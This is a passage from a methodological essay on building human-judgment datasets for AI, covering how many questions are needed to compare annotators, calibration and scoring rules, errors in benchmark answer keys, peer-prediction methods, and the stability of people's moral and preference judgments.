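questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the squared error from one question to the next and d is the difference between the two averages. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With σ = 0.15 and d = 0.02, n is about 880. At 20 minutes a question, that is more than seven weeks of full-time work for each person.

The assumed σ of 0.15 is also fairly optimistic. Someone who is 90% confident in every answer and right nine times out of ten has an average squared error of 0.09, but a standard deviation of 0.24, because each rare mistake has a squared error of 0.81. With that much variation, the designer would need about 2,260 questions.

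Giving both people the same questions helps a lot. When they answer different ones, the designer can't tell whether one of them did worse or simply got harder questions. On shared questions, a hard one tends to raise both scores, and its difficulty partly cancels out when she subtracts one from the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two people's squared errors across questions, the number needed becomes

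n(shared) = n × (1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of questions from 880 to 440, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 180. The designer can estimate the correlation from a pilot study. But a small shared set covers fewer topics, and annotators can pass answers to each other.

Large differences are much easier to find. About 35 questions each are enough to distinguish an annotator with an average of 0.10 from one with 0.20. The typical volunteer in the 2018 project answered five. With that few questions and the same σ, two people's averages would have to differ by about 0.27 to be distinguishable, which is more than the difference between perfect answers and answering 50% every time. A sensible designer would use a few dozen shared questions to remove clearly weak annotators and would not try to rank the rest.

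Dataset designers also have to test the people they select on new questions. In *Understanding Human Judgments of Causality* (2019), Kazama, Suhara and colleagues asked online workers to judge from scatterplots which of two variables, if either, caused the other. Sixty workers answered each set of 12 questions. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring third in each set, split the rest into "experts" and "non-experts" by their scores, and compared the two groups on those same questions. The experts' majority vote was right 60% of the time and the non-experts' 43.3%.

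Luck alone could produce a difference between such groups. If all sixty workers had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, the top third would still average about 56% on those 12 questions and the middle third about 39%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kazama and colleagues, who report majority votes rather than individual averages. But without a second set of questions, nobody can tell how much of the experts' lead was skill.

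The dataset should list each annotator's relevant credentials, how many test questions they answered in each subject, their score on those questions, and whether the designer also used those questions to select annotators.

### Shared blind spots and questions of value

One objection to relying on experts is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Kahneman and Klein give the example of baseball scouts, who had watched players for years but still paid too much attention to how a player looked. If five scouts agree about a young player, it may be only because they share this habit. The players' later performance would reveal the mistake. The objection is most serious for factual questions that nobody can check, because agreement is then often the only evidence that the experts are right.

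A designer can't remove a blind spot that she shares with her experts, but she can make it easier to find. She can recruit people who trained in different places or belong to rival schools of thought, and record each person's training and school. She can also include some questions whose answers will become known later. Outsiders can help too if they ask for reasons and check sources instead of voting, because their votes may be mostly noise, as they would have been in GPQA.

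Experts can also be unrepresentative. A cancer specialist can estimate how many months a treatment will add to a patient's life, but the patient is better qualified to judge whether those months are worth the side effects. Doctors differ from patients in age, income and experience of illness. If a dataset records doctors' preferences as medical knowledge, any system trained on it would reflect those differences.

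This second objection does not apply to the factual part of a question. The remedy is to split the question where possible, so that specialists estimate the likely results and the people affected judge which result is better. Some questions are hard to split. When a lawyer calls a contract clause too risky, for example, she is estimating the chance of a lawsuit and also deciding how much risk is acceptable. The designer can at least ask her for the probability separately.

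### When the system is better than the expert

The other main objection is that an AI system may already know more than the people judging it. A similar problem arose earlier with statistical formulas. Kahneman and Klein describe the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple formulas predicted better than human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every case.

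On GPQA-style questions, the objection is hard to answer. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a specialist 75%, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the model about six times out of seven. A developer who used the specialist's verdicts as the answer key would mark many correct answers wrong, and training on those verdicts could make the model worse.

Scores near 100% need careful interpretation. The NYU post argues that once a model gets more answers "right" than there are sound questions, further gains come from predicting the question writers' mistakes. Nobody knows exactly how many GPQA Diamond questions are sound. GPQA has also been public since 2023, so some models may have seen its questions in training.

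The objection doesn't apply to questions about what people want, since a patient's preference isn't wrong when it differs from a model's answer. It is also weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding it. An expert who could not have found an obscure court ruling can still read it and see that it doesn't support the model's claim. Designers can therefore ask experts to verify particular steps and sources. They can also test experts and models on the same questions with known answers, to show in which subjects the experts are still ahead.

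A system that learns from imperfect experts can outperform them. In a 1970 experiment, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the clinicians' inconsistency, which a formula avoids by applying the same rule every time.

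A model trained on expert judgments could gain in the same way, by averaging out the experts' occasional errors. It would still reproduce any mistake they make consistently. If every scout overrates handsome players, a formula fitted to the scouts' ratings will overrate those players more consistently than any scout does.

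## Calibration: making stated confidence measurable

Even well-qualified judges make mistakes, and a dataset is far more useful if their stated confidence shows how often. A person is calibrated if each probability she states matches how often the claims she gives that probability turn out to be true. For example, nine in ten of the claims she holds at 90% are true.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give the example of a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days. If he forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, he is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns anything from his forecasts. A specialist who is right 95% of the time but always states 70% confidence is underconfident and therefore badly calibrated, yet most people would rather have her answers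 than his.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and the truth, depends on both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Sort a person's N answers into groups by stated probability. Group k contains n_k answers with probability f_k, and a share o_k of them are true. Across all groups, the share of true claims is o. Then

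Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Suppose an annotator assigns 90% confidence to 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and 30% confidence to 50 others, of which 15 are true. In total, 55 of the 100 claims are true.

- Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Her 90% claims were true only 80% of the time, and her 30% claims matched exactly, which gives (50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0²) / 100 = 0.005.
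- Resolution measures how well her groups separate true claims from false ones, so higher is better. Both 80% and 30% are 25 points away from the overall 55%, which gives 0.25² = 0.0625.
- Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

Her Brier score is 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. Overconfidence accounts for only 0.005 of that, so replacing each of her 90% answers with 80% would improve her score only to 0.185. No such correction can improve her resolution, because that would require knowing which of her 90% claims were false. A designer can therefore correct steady overconfidence afterwards, given enough answers to measure it, but can do little with a judge whose probabilities don't separate true claims from false ones.

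The split is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same probability, so grouping answers from 85% to 95% introduces a small discrepancy. Designers should also say which version of the score they use. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

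Some researchers also report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, weighted by the size of each group. In the example it is 0.05. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports it alongside the Brier score because a forecaster who separates true from false well can get a good Brier score while being overconfident. Such overconfidence matters to anyone who must weigh a probability against possible harm, such as a patient considering an operation.

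### Why honest probabilities score best

If an annotator believes that a claim has probability q of being true and reports p, the squared error she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term. The first term is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward people for reporting their confidence honestly. Suppose the designer penalises the distance between stated confidence and the truth, instead of the square of that distance. Someone who believes a claim at 70% then expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she does better by exaggerating.

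The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is more sensitive to extreme errors than the Brier score. When a person is wrong, raising her stated confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases her squared error from 0.98 to 0.998, but it increases her logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9, and at 100% that penalty is infinite. The Brier score is probably the better choice for annotators, because one careless click on "certain" shouldn't ruin a whole record.

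Under a proper scoring rule, annotators get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the incentive is small. An annotator who believes 70% and says 80% adds only 0.01 to her expected squared error. If the designer pays a dollar per point, she loses one cent, which is too little to motivate another ten minutes of thought. Prizes for the top few places can also remove the incentive to report honestly, since a mediocre forecaster's best hope of winning is to make extreme predictions and get lucky. The Good Judgment Project published rankings but paid a flat amount to everyone who made at least 25 forecasts and stayed until the end of the year.

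### What the dataset has to contain

Clicks on "A" or "B" don't record confidence, so measuring calibration requires annotators to state a number and know what it means. Solomon and colleagues, who found that faster annotators were better calibrated, asked for a number from 0 (certainly not a match) to 100 (certainly a match), with 50 as neutral. They then rescaled the answers so that 50 became zero confidence and 100 became full confidence, and subtracted each person's accuracy. An annotator who answers 75 and is right 75% of the time therefore gets a confidence of 50% and looks underconfident by 25 points. If annotators meant their numbers as probabilities, some of the reported underconfidence may come from the rescaling. The instructions in a new dataset should explicitly ask for probabilities.

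For questions with several possible outcomes, the Good Judgment Project made forecasters give every outcome a probability, and the probabilities had to total 100%. Moore and colleagues say that this reduces the inflated probabilities people give when they focus on a single outcome.

The questions also have to resolve, meaning that someone can eventually determine the answer using a rule fixed in advance. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives the example of whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, to be settled by the statistics office's release of 13 August. The 2018 project's statement about a jet engine that "no one wants" had no such rule.

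Finally, each person has to answer enough questions. Suppose the designer wants to know whether someone's 90% claims are really true 90% of the time or only 80%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)²,

which is about 85 judgments. To distinguish 90% from 85%, she needs about 315. Only judgments at 90% confidence count towards these totals. If the annotator is that confident about one question in five, the designer needs about 425 questions from her to get the 85, or 140 hours of work at 20 minutes each. The average forecaster in the Good Judgment Project answered 65.

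With fewer answers, even perfectly calibrated people can look miscalibrated. If such a person makes ten claims at 90% confidence, she will get exactly nine right only 39% of the time, and her accuracy will differ from 90% by about seven points on average.

Researchers can measure calibration with less data by comparing a person's average confidence across all her answers with the share she got right. For someone who is right about 70% of the time, roughly 165 answers in total are enough to detect a ten-point gap. But if she is overconfident about easy questions and underconfident about hard ones, the two errors can cancel out.

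Pooling many people's answers is even cheaper, but it has the same weakness. If half of the annotators are right 95% of the time when they say 80%, and the other half are right 65% of the time, the group looks perfectly calibrated even though no individual is. A thousand people answering the same ten questions also provide much less information than 10,000 independent answers would, because one surprising outcome makes most of them wrong together. Designers should therefore consider the number of questions as well as the number of answers when estimating the result's uncertainty.

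### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key make good judges look overconfident. If a judge is right with probability a, and a random share e of the yes-or-no answers in the key are wrong, she agrees with the key with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The table shows what happens to perfectly calibrated judges when 10% of the key is wrong.

| Stated confidence, and true share right | Share that appears right |
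|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 89% |

Scoring against this key lowers the best judges' scores the most and doesn't affect the scores of people who are guessing. If a designer used it to penalize overconfidence, her best annotators would learn to understate what they know.

If the designer knows the key's error rate e, she can recover the true rate by subtracting e from the apparent rate and dividing by 1 − 2e. For the 95% judge, that is (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. This works only if the errors are random. Mistakes in real keys probably cluster on hard questions, and if the key's writers share a misconception with the judges, the errors make the judges look better than they are.

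Careful expert work doesn't prevent such errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Some of these may have had correct final answers, but the month before, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

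SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, has a similar history. Automatic tests check whether a program solves each problem. Three software engineers had independently reviewed every problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers looked at each, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Many tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features nobody had asked for.

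OpenAI chose problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 16% of the set would be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

Mathematics and programming have unusually definite answers, so answer keys for political claims or lectures are unlikely to contain fewer errors. Both audits suggest that designers can find errors with little effort by rechecking the questions where strong judges or AI systems disagree with the key. But a designer who checks only those questions will find only the errors that lowered the judges' scores, and every correction will raise them. She should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct.

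### How well calibrated people are

Psychologists have found overconfidence in physicians, investors, entrepreneurs and bridge players, among others. Moore and colleagues cite a 2000 review that estimated it at about nine percentage points. They also describe a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists became more confident in their diagnoses as they read more of a patient's life story, but not correspondingly more accurate. This result is a concern for anyone who wants people to spend longer on their judgments. The paid workers in the 2018 pilot showed much the same pattern on political statements.

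One early study gave participants 45 minutes of calibration training and then 22 one-hour test sessions. Training of this kind had modest benefits, which faded and were mostly limited to tasks like the ones people had practised.

Results from the Good Judgment Project are more encouraging. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events. Most spent several hours a week on research, which makes many of their forecasts deliberative judgments. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

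| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly lowered people's confidence, and working in teams mostly raised their accuracy. The training warned people about overconfidence and excessive caution, and let them test their confidence on questions with known answers. It also told them to ask how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. Chang and colleagues followed the experiment for a fourth year and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Their data overlap heavily with those of Moore and colleagues, so the two results are not independent. Chang and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and concluded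 that simply telling people about biases works worst and that lasting improvement probably needs repeated feedback and practice.

Forecasters were poorly calibrated when they were most certain. They claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts made at 95%. Random errors in the answer key can't explain this, because they wouldn't make the more confident group less accurate. Perhaps some people misread the question or used 100% to mean "very likely". A new dataset's interface could ask annotators to confirm any answer of 0% or 100%.

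Additional years in the tournament did not improve calibration, and people's ratings of their own expertise poorly predicted both their calibration and their accuracy. A dataset designer therefore can't use self-rated expertise in place of a measured record.

The project's volunteers were also unusual. About 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and they chose which questions to answer. Anyone who skipped a question got the median score of the others in the same condition or team, so it made sense to skip unless they expected to beat the median. Annotators who can't choose their questions will probably be less well calibrated. Overconfidence also varied a lot between forecasters, with a standard deviation of 7 to 13 points depending on the condition. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points if each forecaster answered 65 questions.

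### Forecasting after AI caught up

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

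Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison gets less reliable with time. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the institute has to adjust statistically for question difficulty because the newest models and its original superforecasters have no questions in common. However, a more recent test gave a similar result. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

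All of these results concern overall accuracy, so they don't show whether people or machines are better calibrated. But they do create a problem for a dataset, because an annotator can now get a good probability by asking an AI system or copying the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A person who copied those prices would also look well calibrated, but her record wouldn't measure her own judgment. Questions used to measure calibration should therefore have no public market price, and annotators should answer at least some of them under supervision.

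### Does calibration carry over to questions nobody can check?

An annotator who is well calibrated on 400 questions with known answers may be less well calibrated when she says she is 90% sure that a legal argument is sound. Calibration training has often helped only on tasks similar to those used in training. Overconfidence tends to be greatest on hard questions, and questions without checkable answers are often hard. People also get no feedback on these questions, so they can stay miscalibrated for an entire career.

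Nobody can test this carry-over directly, since a test would need the missing answers. The nearest evidence comes from carry-over between kinds of question that people can check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test in which AI systems that were good at ordinary forecasts did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The skill did not carry over even though the two kinds of question look very similar. However, the systems were about a year old at the time of the article, and people may not share their difficulty.

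The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows a different limit. In 2022 the institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had been about equally accurate on them. We therefore can't use their short-term records to decide which group to believe if they disagree about the end of the century.

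A designer can at least measure how much calibration worsens when the subject changes. She could estimate each annotator's overconfidence on geography and economics, use it to correct the same person's probabilities on medicine and law, and see whether the correction helps. If it doesn't help on these subjects, where the answers are known, she has no reason to expect it to help on questions without known answers. If it does, that is some evidence that it will also help on those questions, but the evidence is weaker the less they resemble the checkable ones. She should mix checkable and uncheckable questions so that annotators can't tell which answers will be scored. Otherwise they may save their effort for the scored ones.

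### Scoring judges when no answer will arrive

Several methods score judges against each other instead of against an answer key. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the designer uses each judge's report to forecast what another judge will say, and pays the first judge based on the forecast's accuracy.

Suppose half of all lectures are sound, and judges working alone reach the right verdict 80% of the time. A judge who finds a lecture sound should expect a second judge to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The designer therefore treats a report of "sound" as a 68% forecast that the next judge will say "sound", treats "unsound" as a 32% forecast, and penalizes the first judge by the forecast's squared error. If she finds the lecture sound, her expected penalty is 0.22 for reporting "sound" and 0.35 for reporting "unsound".

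This works only if the designer knows those percentages, the judges believe them, and the other judges are honest. If both judges say "sound" every time without watching anything, each gets a penalty of 0.10, which is less than they would get for honest work. The method also works badly for deliberative judgments. A judge who spends three hours finding a false source in a polished lecture will lose money for reporting it if everyone else has skimmed. A designer can limit both problems by sometimes comparing a judge with a trusted expert instead of a peer.

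Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the designer to know any percentages in advance. Judges give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer earns

log(actual share choosing it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and judges earn a second score for predicting the shares well. If 40% call a lecture unsound when people predicted 25%, each of them earns log(1.6), or 0.47. The 60% who call it sound, against a prediction of 75%, earn log(0.8), or −0.22. So the method rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

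This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A judge who finds the lecture unsound expects more people to agree with her than the others would predict, so her real opinion is the one she should expect to be more common than the group predicts. The proof assumes that judges start from the same beliefs, that those who share an opinion draw the same conclusions from it, and that there are very many judges. Thirty judges is still not very many, yet at five hours each they would spend 150 hours on one question.

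Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose between answers. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many wrongly say yes. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know others will get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted. Someone who has researched a claim for an hour can often predict other people's mistakes too, because she remembers what she thought before she looked. But the method fails if the informed minority doesn't realise it is a minority, or if everyone shares the mistake.

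Peer prediction and the truth serum encourage people to report what they think, but they can't measure calibration because they don't show how often people who say 90% are right. To measure it, the designer has to ask a question whose answer will later be known. For example, she can ask annotators for the probability that a panel of experts, with a week to study the lecture, will call it sound. Once the panel gives its verdict, she can apply the Brier score as usual.

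The panel can examine just a random tenth of the questions. As long as annotators don't know which ones, they still get the best expected score by predicting honestly. With 1,000 questions, three experts per panel and five hours per expert, this takes 1,500 hours instead of 15,000. The designer has to fix who sits on the panel and what evidence they see before anyone makes a prediction, and the panel must not see the predictions.

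The method assumes that the panel is a good guide to the truth. An annotator who is 95% sure that a lecture is sound, and who expects the panel to err at random one time in ten, should predict its approval at 86%, the same figure that a faulty key produced earlier. Here 86% is her honest answer, so it won't make her look overconfident. But if she has found a flaw that she thinks the panel will miss, she can expect to score better by predicting approval. The designer should therefore ask for two probabilities, one that the lecture is sound and one that the panel will say so, and score only the second. Where the two differ widely, the annotator may know something the experts don't, and her rationale is worth showing to the panel after it has voted.

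## Judgments with no checkable answer: stability and disagreement

A panel of experts can serve as an answer key for whether a lecture is sound, but not for which of two patients should get the only available kidney or which of two stories is more moving. A judge who disagrees about the kidney may care more about waiting time than the panel does. Yet some judgments of this kind are clearly worse than others. If a judge misread a patient's file, or would have chosen differently had the patients appeared in the opposite order, her answer is weak evidence of what she values.

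### Three tests that a poor judgment can pass

The simplest test of a judgment with no checkable answer is to ask the same question again later. Test-retest stability is how often people give the same answer both times. If a judge picks one patient on Monday and the other on Friday, and has learned nothing in between, at least one of her answers misrepresents her view. But a prejudice can be very stable. A manager who marks down every applicant with a foreign name will probably do it again next month. Changing one's mind for a good reason also lowers measured stability.

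A designer can also reword the question or change the order of the options. People choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die, although the facts are the same. But a judge can pass this test by ignoring most of what she reads. If she always gives the kidney to the patient who drank less, she will pick the same patient however the designer words or arranges the other facts.

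The most demanding test is to show the judge the best arguments against her answer and ask whether she still endorses it. This comes closest to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, and it allows her to change her mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) applies a similar standard to AI systems that influence what people want, requiring that people endorse the resulting changes on reflection. A dogmatist can pass this test by dismissing everything she reads. A more troubling case is a woman whose family taught her from childhood that her wishes count for less than her brothers', and who may read the objections carefully and still sincerely stand by her view. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value.

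Good judgments can fail this test too, because people can abandon a sensible view after hearing a slick argument. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, and showing people counterarguments is a stronger intervention. A designer who uses the test should therefore keep each person's answers from before and after the arguments, and give everyone arguments for both sides.

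The manager's prejudice could pass all three tests, so the tests are more useful for finding answers that need a closer look than for confirming that an answer is good.

### The same kidney patients, several days apart

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people contradict themselves on a moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient:

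- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- hours of work per week after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the kidney.

The researchers planned five sessions of 60 pairs, with up to three days between sessions. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

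Every session included the same six pairs of patients, each shown twice. The researchers shuffled the facts and the patients' positions so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs. In two of the pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two harder pairs, two facts favoured each patient and the other four were ties. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

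For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often a person departed from her own more common answer. The average was 6 to 20%, and clearly higher on the harder pairs. People's answers were also less stable when they considered more of the facts, and slightly less stable when they took longer, probably because they spent longer on the hard choices.

These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but two of her answers chosen at random will differ 36% of the time. Someone who chose by coin toss all ten times would depart from her more common answer only about 38% of the time, so the average participant was about halfway between perfect consistency and coin-tossing on the hardest pairs.

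The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and 60 pairs a session probably left little time for each. Transplant doctors who spent an hour on a case might be steadier, but this study didn't test that.

### A change of mind or noise

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of preference from arbitrary ones. If a participant gradually concludes, after seeing many patients, that children should count for more than she first thought, an AI system meant to reflect her values should take account of that change. If she picks the other patient only because she is tired and has stopped reading, the system should ignore that choice.

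The researchers looked for signs of each in people's choices. For every session, they fitted a statistical model to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. They then checked how closely the models from different sessions matched, and split the participants at the median on both kinds of stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Estimated weights across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
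|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and on fewer as time passed |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Began with more facts, then relied on fewer |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Relied on many facts, and changed their weights a lot |

The researchers split people at the median, so about half count as unstable by definition. Some of the changes in weights in the last row may also be estimation error. With only 60 choices to estimate eight weights, a few careless answers can move the estimates even if the person's values have stayed the same.

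The people who came to rely on fewer facts are the clearest example of why choices alone can't separate reflection from noise, because two explanations predict the same choices. They may have become tired and looked at only one or two facts to save effort, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers. Or making the choices may have helped them work out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better.

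People who kept using many facts are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may believe that every patient deserves a fresh look. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

More repeats would help a little to distinguish a lasting change of mind from noise. A lasting change might produce the answers A, A, A, A, B, B, while noise might produce A, B, A, A, B, A. But if someone gives four A's and two B's in random order, 2 of the 15 possible orders will look like a lasting change, with both B's at the start or both at the end. Even a lasting switch in answers may only mean that the person has found a shortcut.

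Few people change their ethical views in ten minutes, so when a judge answers the same question differently within a session, the difference is mostly noise. The rate of these contradictions is a useful baseline. If judges contradict themselves more often than this after a fortnight, something besides noise has probably changed their answers. To find out what, the designer can show a judge both answers and ask which one she stands by and why. Choice-blindness experiments show that people sometimes invent such reasons. But if a judge says she had overlooked a patient's nine years on the waiting list, the designer can at least check that the file contains this fact.

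### Answers without an opinion behind them

Some unstable answers may not reflect any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers should check for this before they combine people's answers. They describe a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same policy questions months apart. On many issues, the correlation between many people's first and second answers was near zero. Converse called such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

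Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response.

| Kind of response | What it is | How a designer might detect it | What the dataset needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | Different answers to the same item at different times | Repeated items across sessions |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Equivalent items with varied wording |
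| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task, or groups of people understand it differently | Illogical answers to clear cases, or items that work differently in different groups | Clear cases, information about annotators, and several items on the same concept |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's values or tastes | Consistent answers on these tests | All of the above |

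They also recommend randomising the order of options to catch people who settle for the first acceptable one. They suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences, and repairing the task where it causes artifacts. Only genuine preferences are ready to use for training.

To look for these kinds of response, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same greeting and polite reply at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

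These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks were classified as non-attitudes.

The categories are also hard to separate in practice. Someone who constructs a preference on the spot may construct a different one next week and so look like someone with no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated items can't distinguish the two. Consistency tests also miss differences in interpretation. If one judge always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Interviews can reveal the misunderstanding.

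Ghafouri and colleagues ran the wording test on another dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 online workers rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Most requests were borderline because Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement instead of averaging it away. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

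But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. On average, people rated one of the reactor requests 15 points lower than the other, perhaps because its mention of maximising power output sounded more like ordinary engineering. If so, some of them were responding to a real difference in meaning.

### Removing the inconsistent judges

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators raised the average harm rating and flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff for "harmful".

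The appendix gives lower numbers. Panels of the more consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels of the less consistent annotators did so on 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. If it does, filtering out the less consistent annotators changed about one verdict in nine.

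A bigger problem is how PluriHarms measured inconsistency. No participant rated the same prompt twice, so PluriHarms grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. It then divided this by the variation expected from grouping the same person's ratings at random.

This measure can penalise people for making distinctions. Suppose five requests about drugs range from a pharmacology question to a recipe for poison. One annotator rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95. Another dislikes the subject and rates them all 90. The second annotator will look more consistent on this measure, even though the first judged more carefully. This is likely to happen in PluriHarms because its prompts range from harmless to dangerous by design.

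The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. It could also mean that their measure gives higher consistency scores to people who condemn whole topics. A designer who kept only the more consistent annotators might therefore make a dataset stricter without making it more reliable.

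### Objections to testing and filtering

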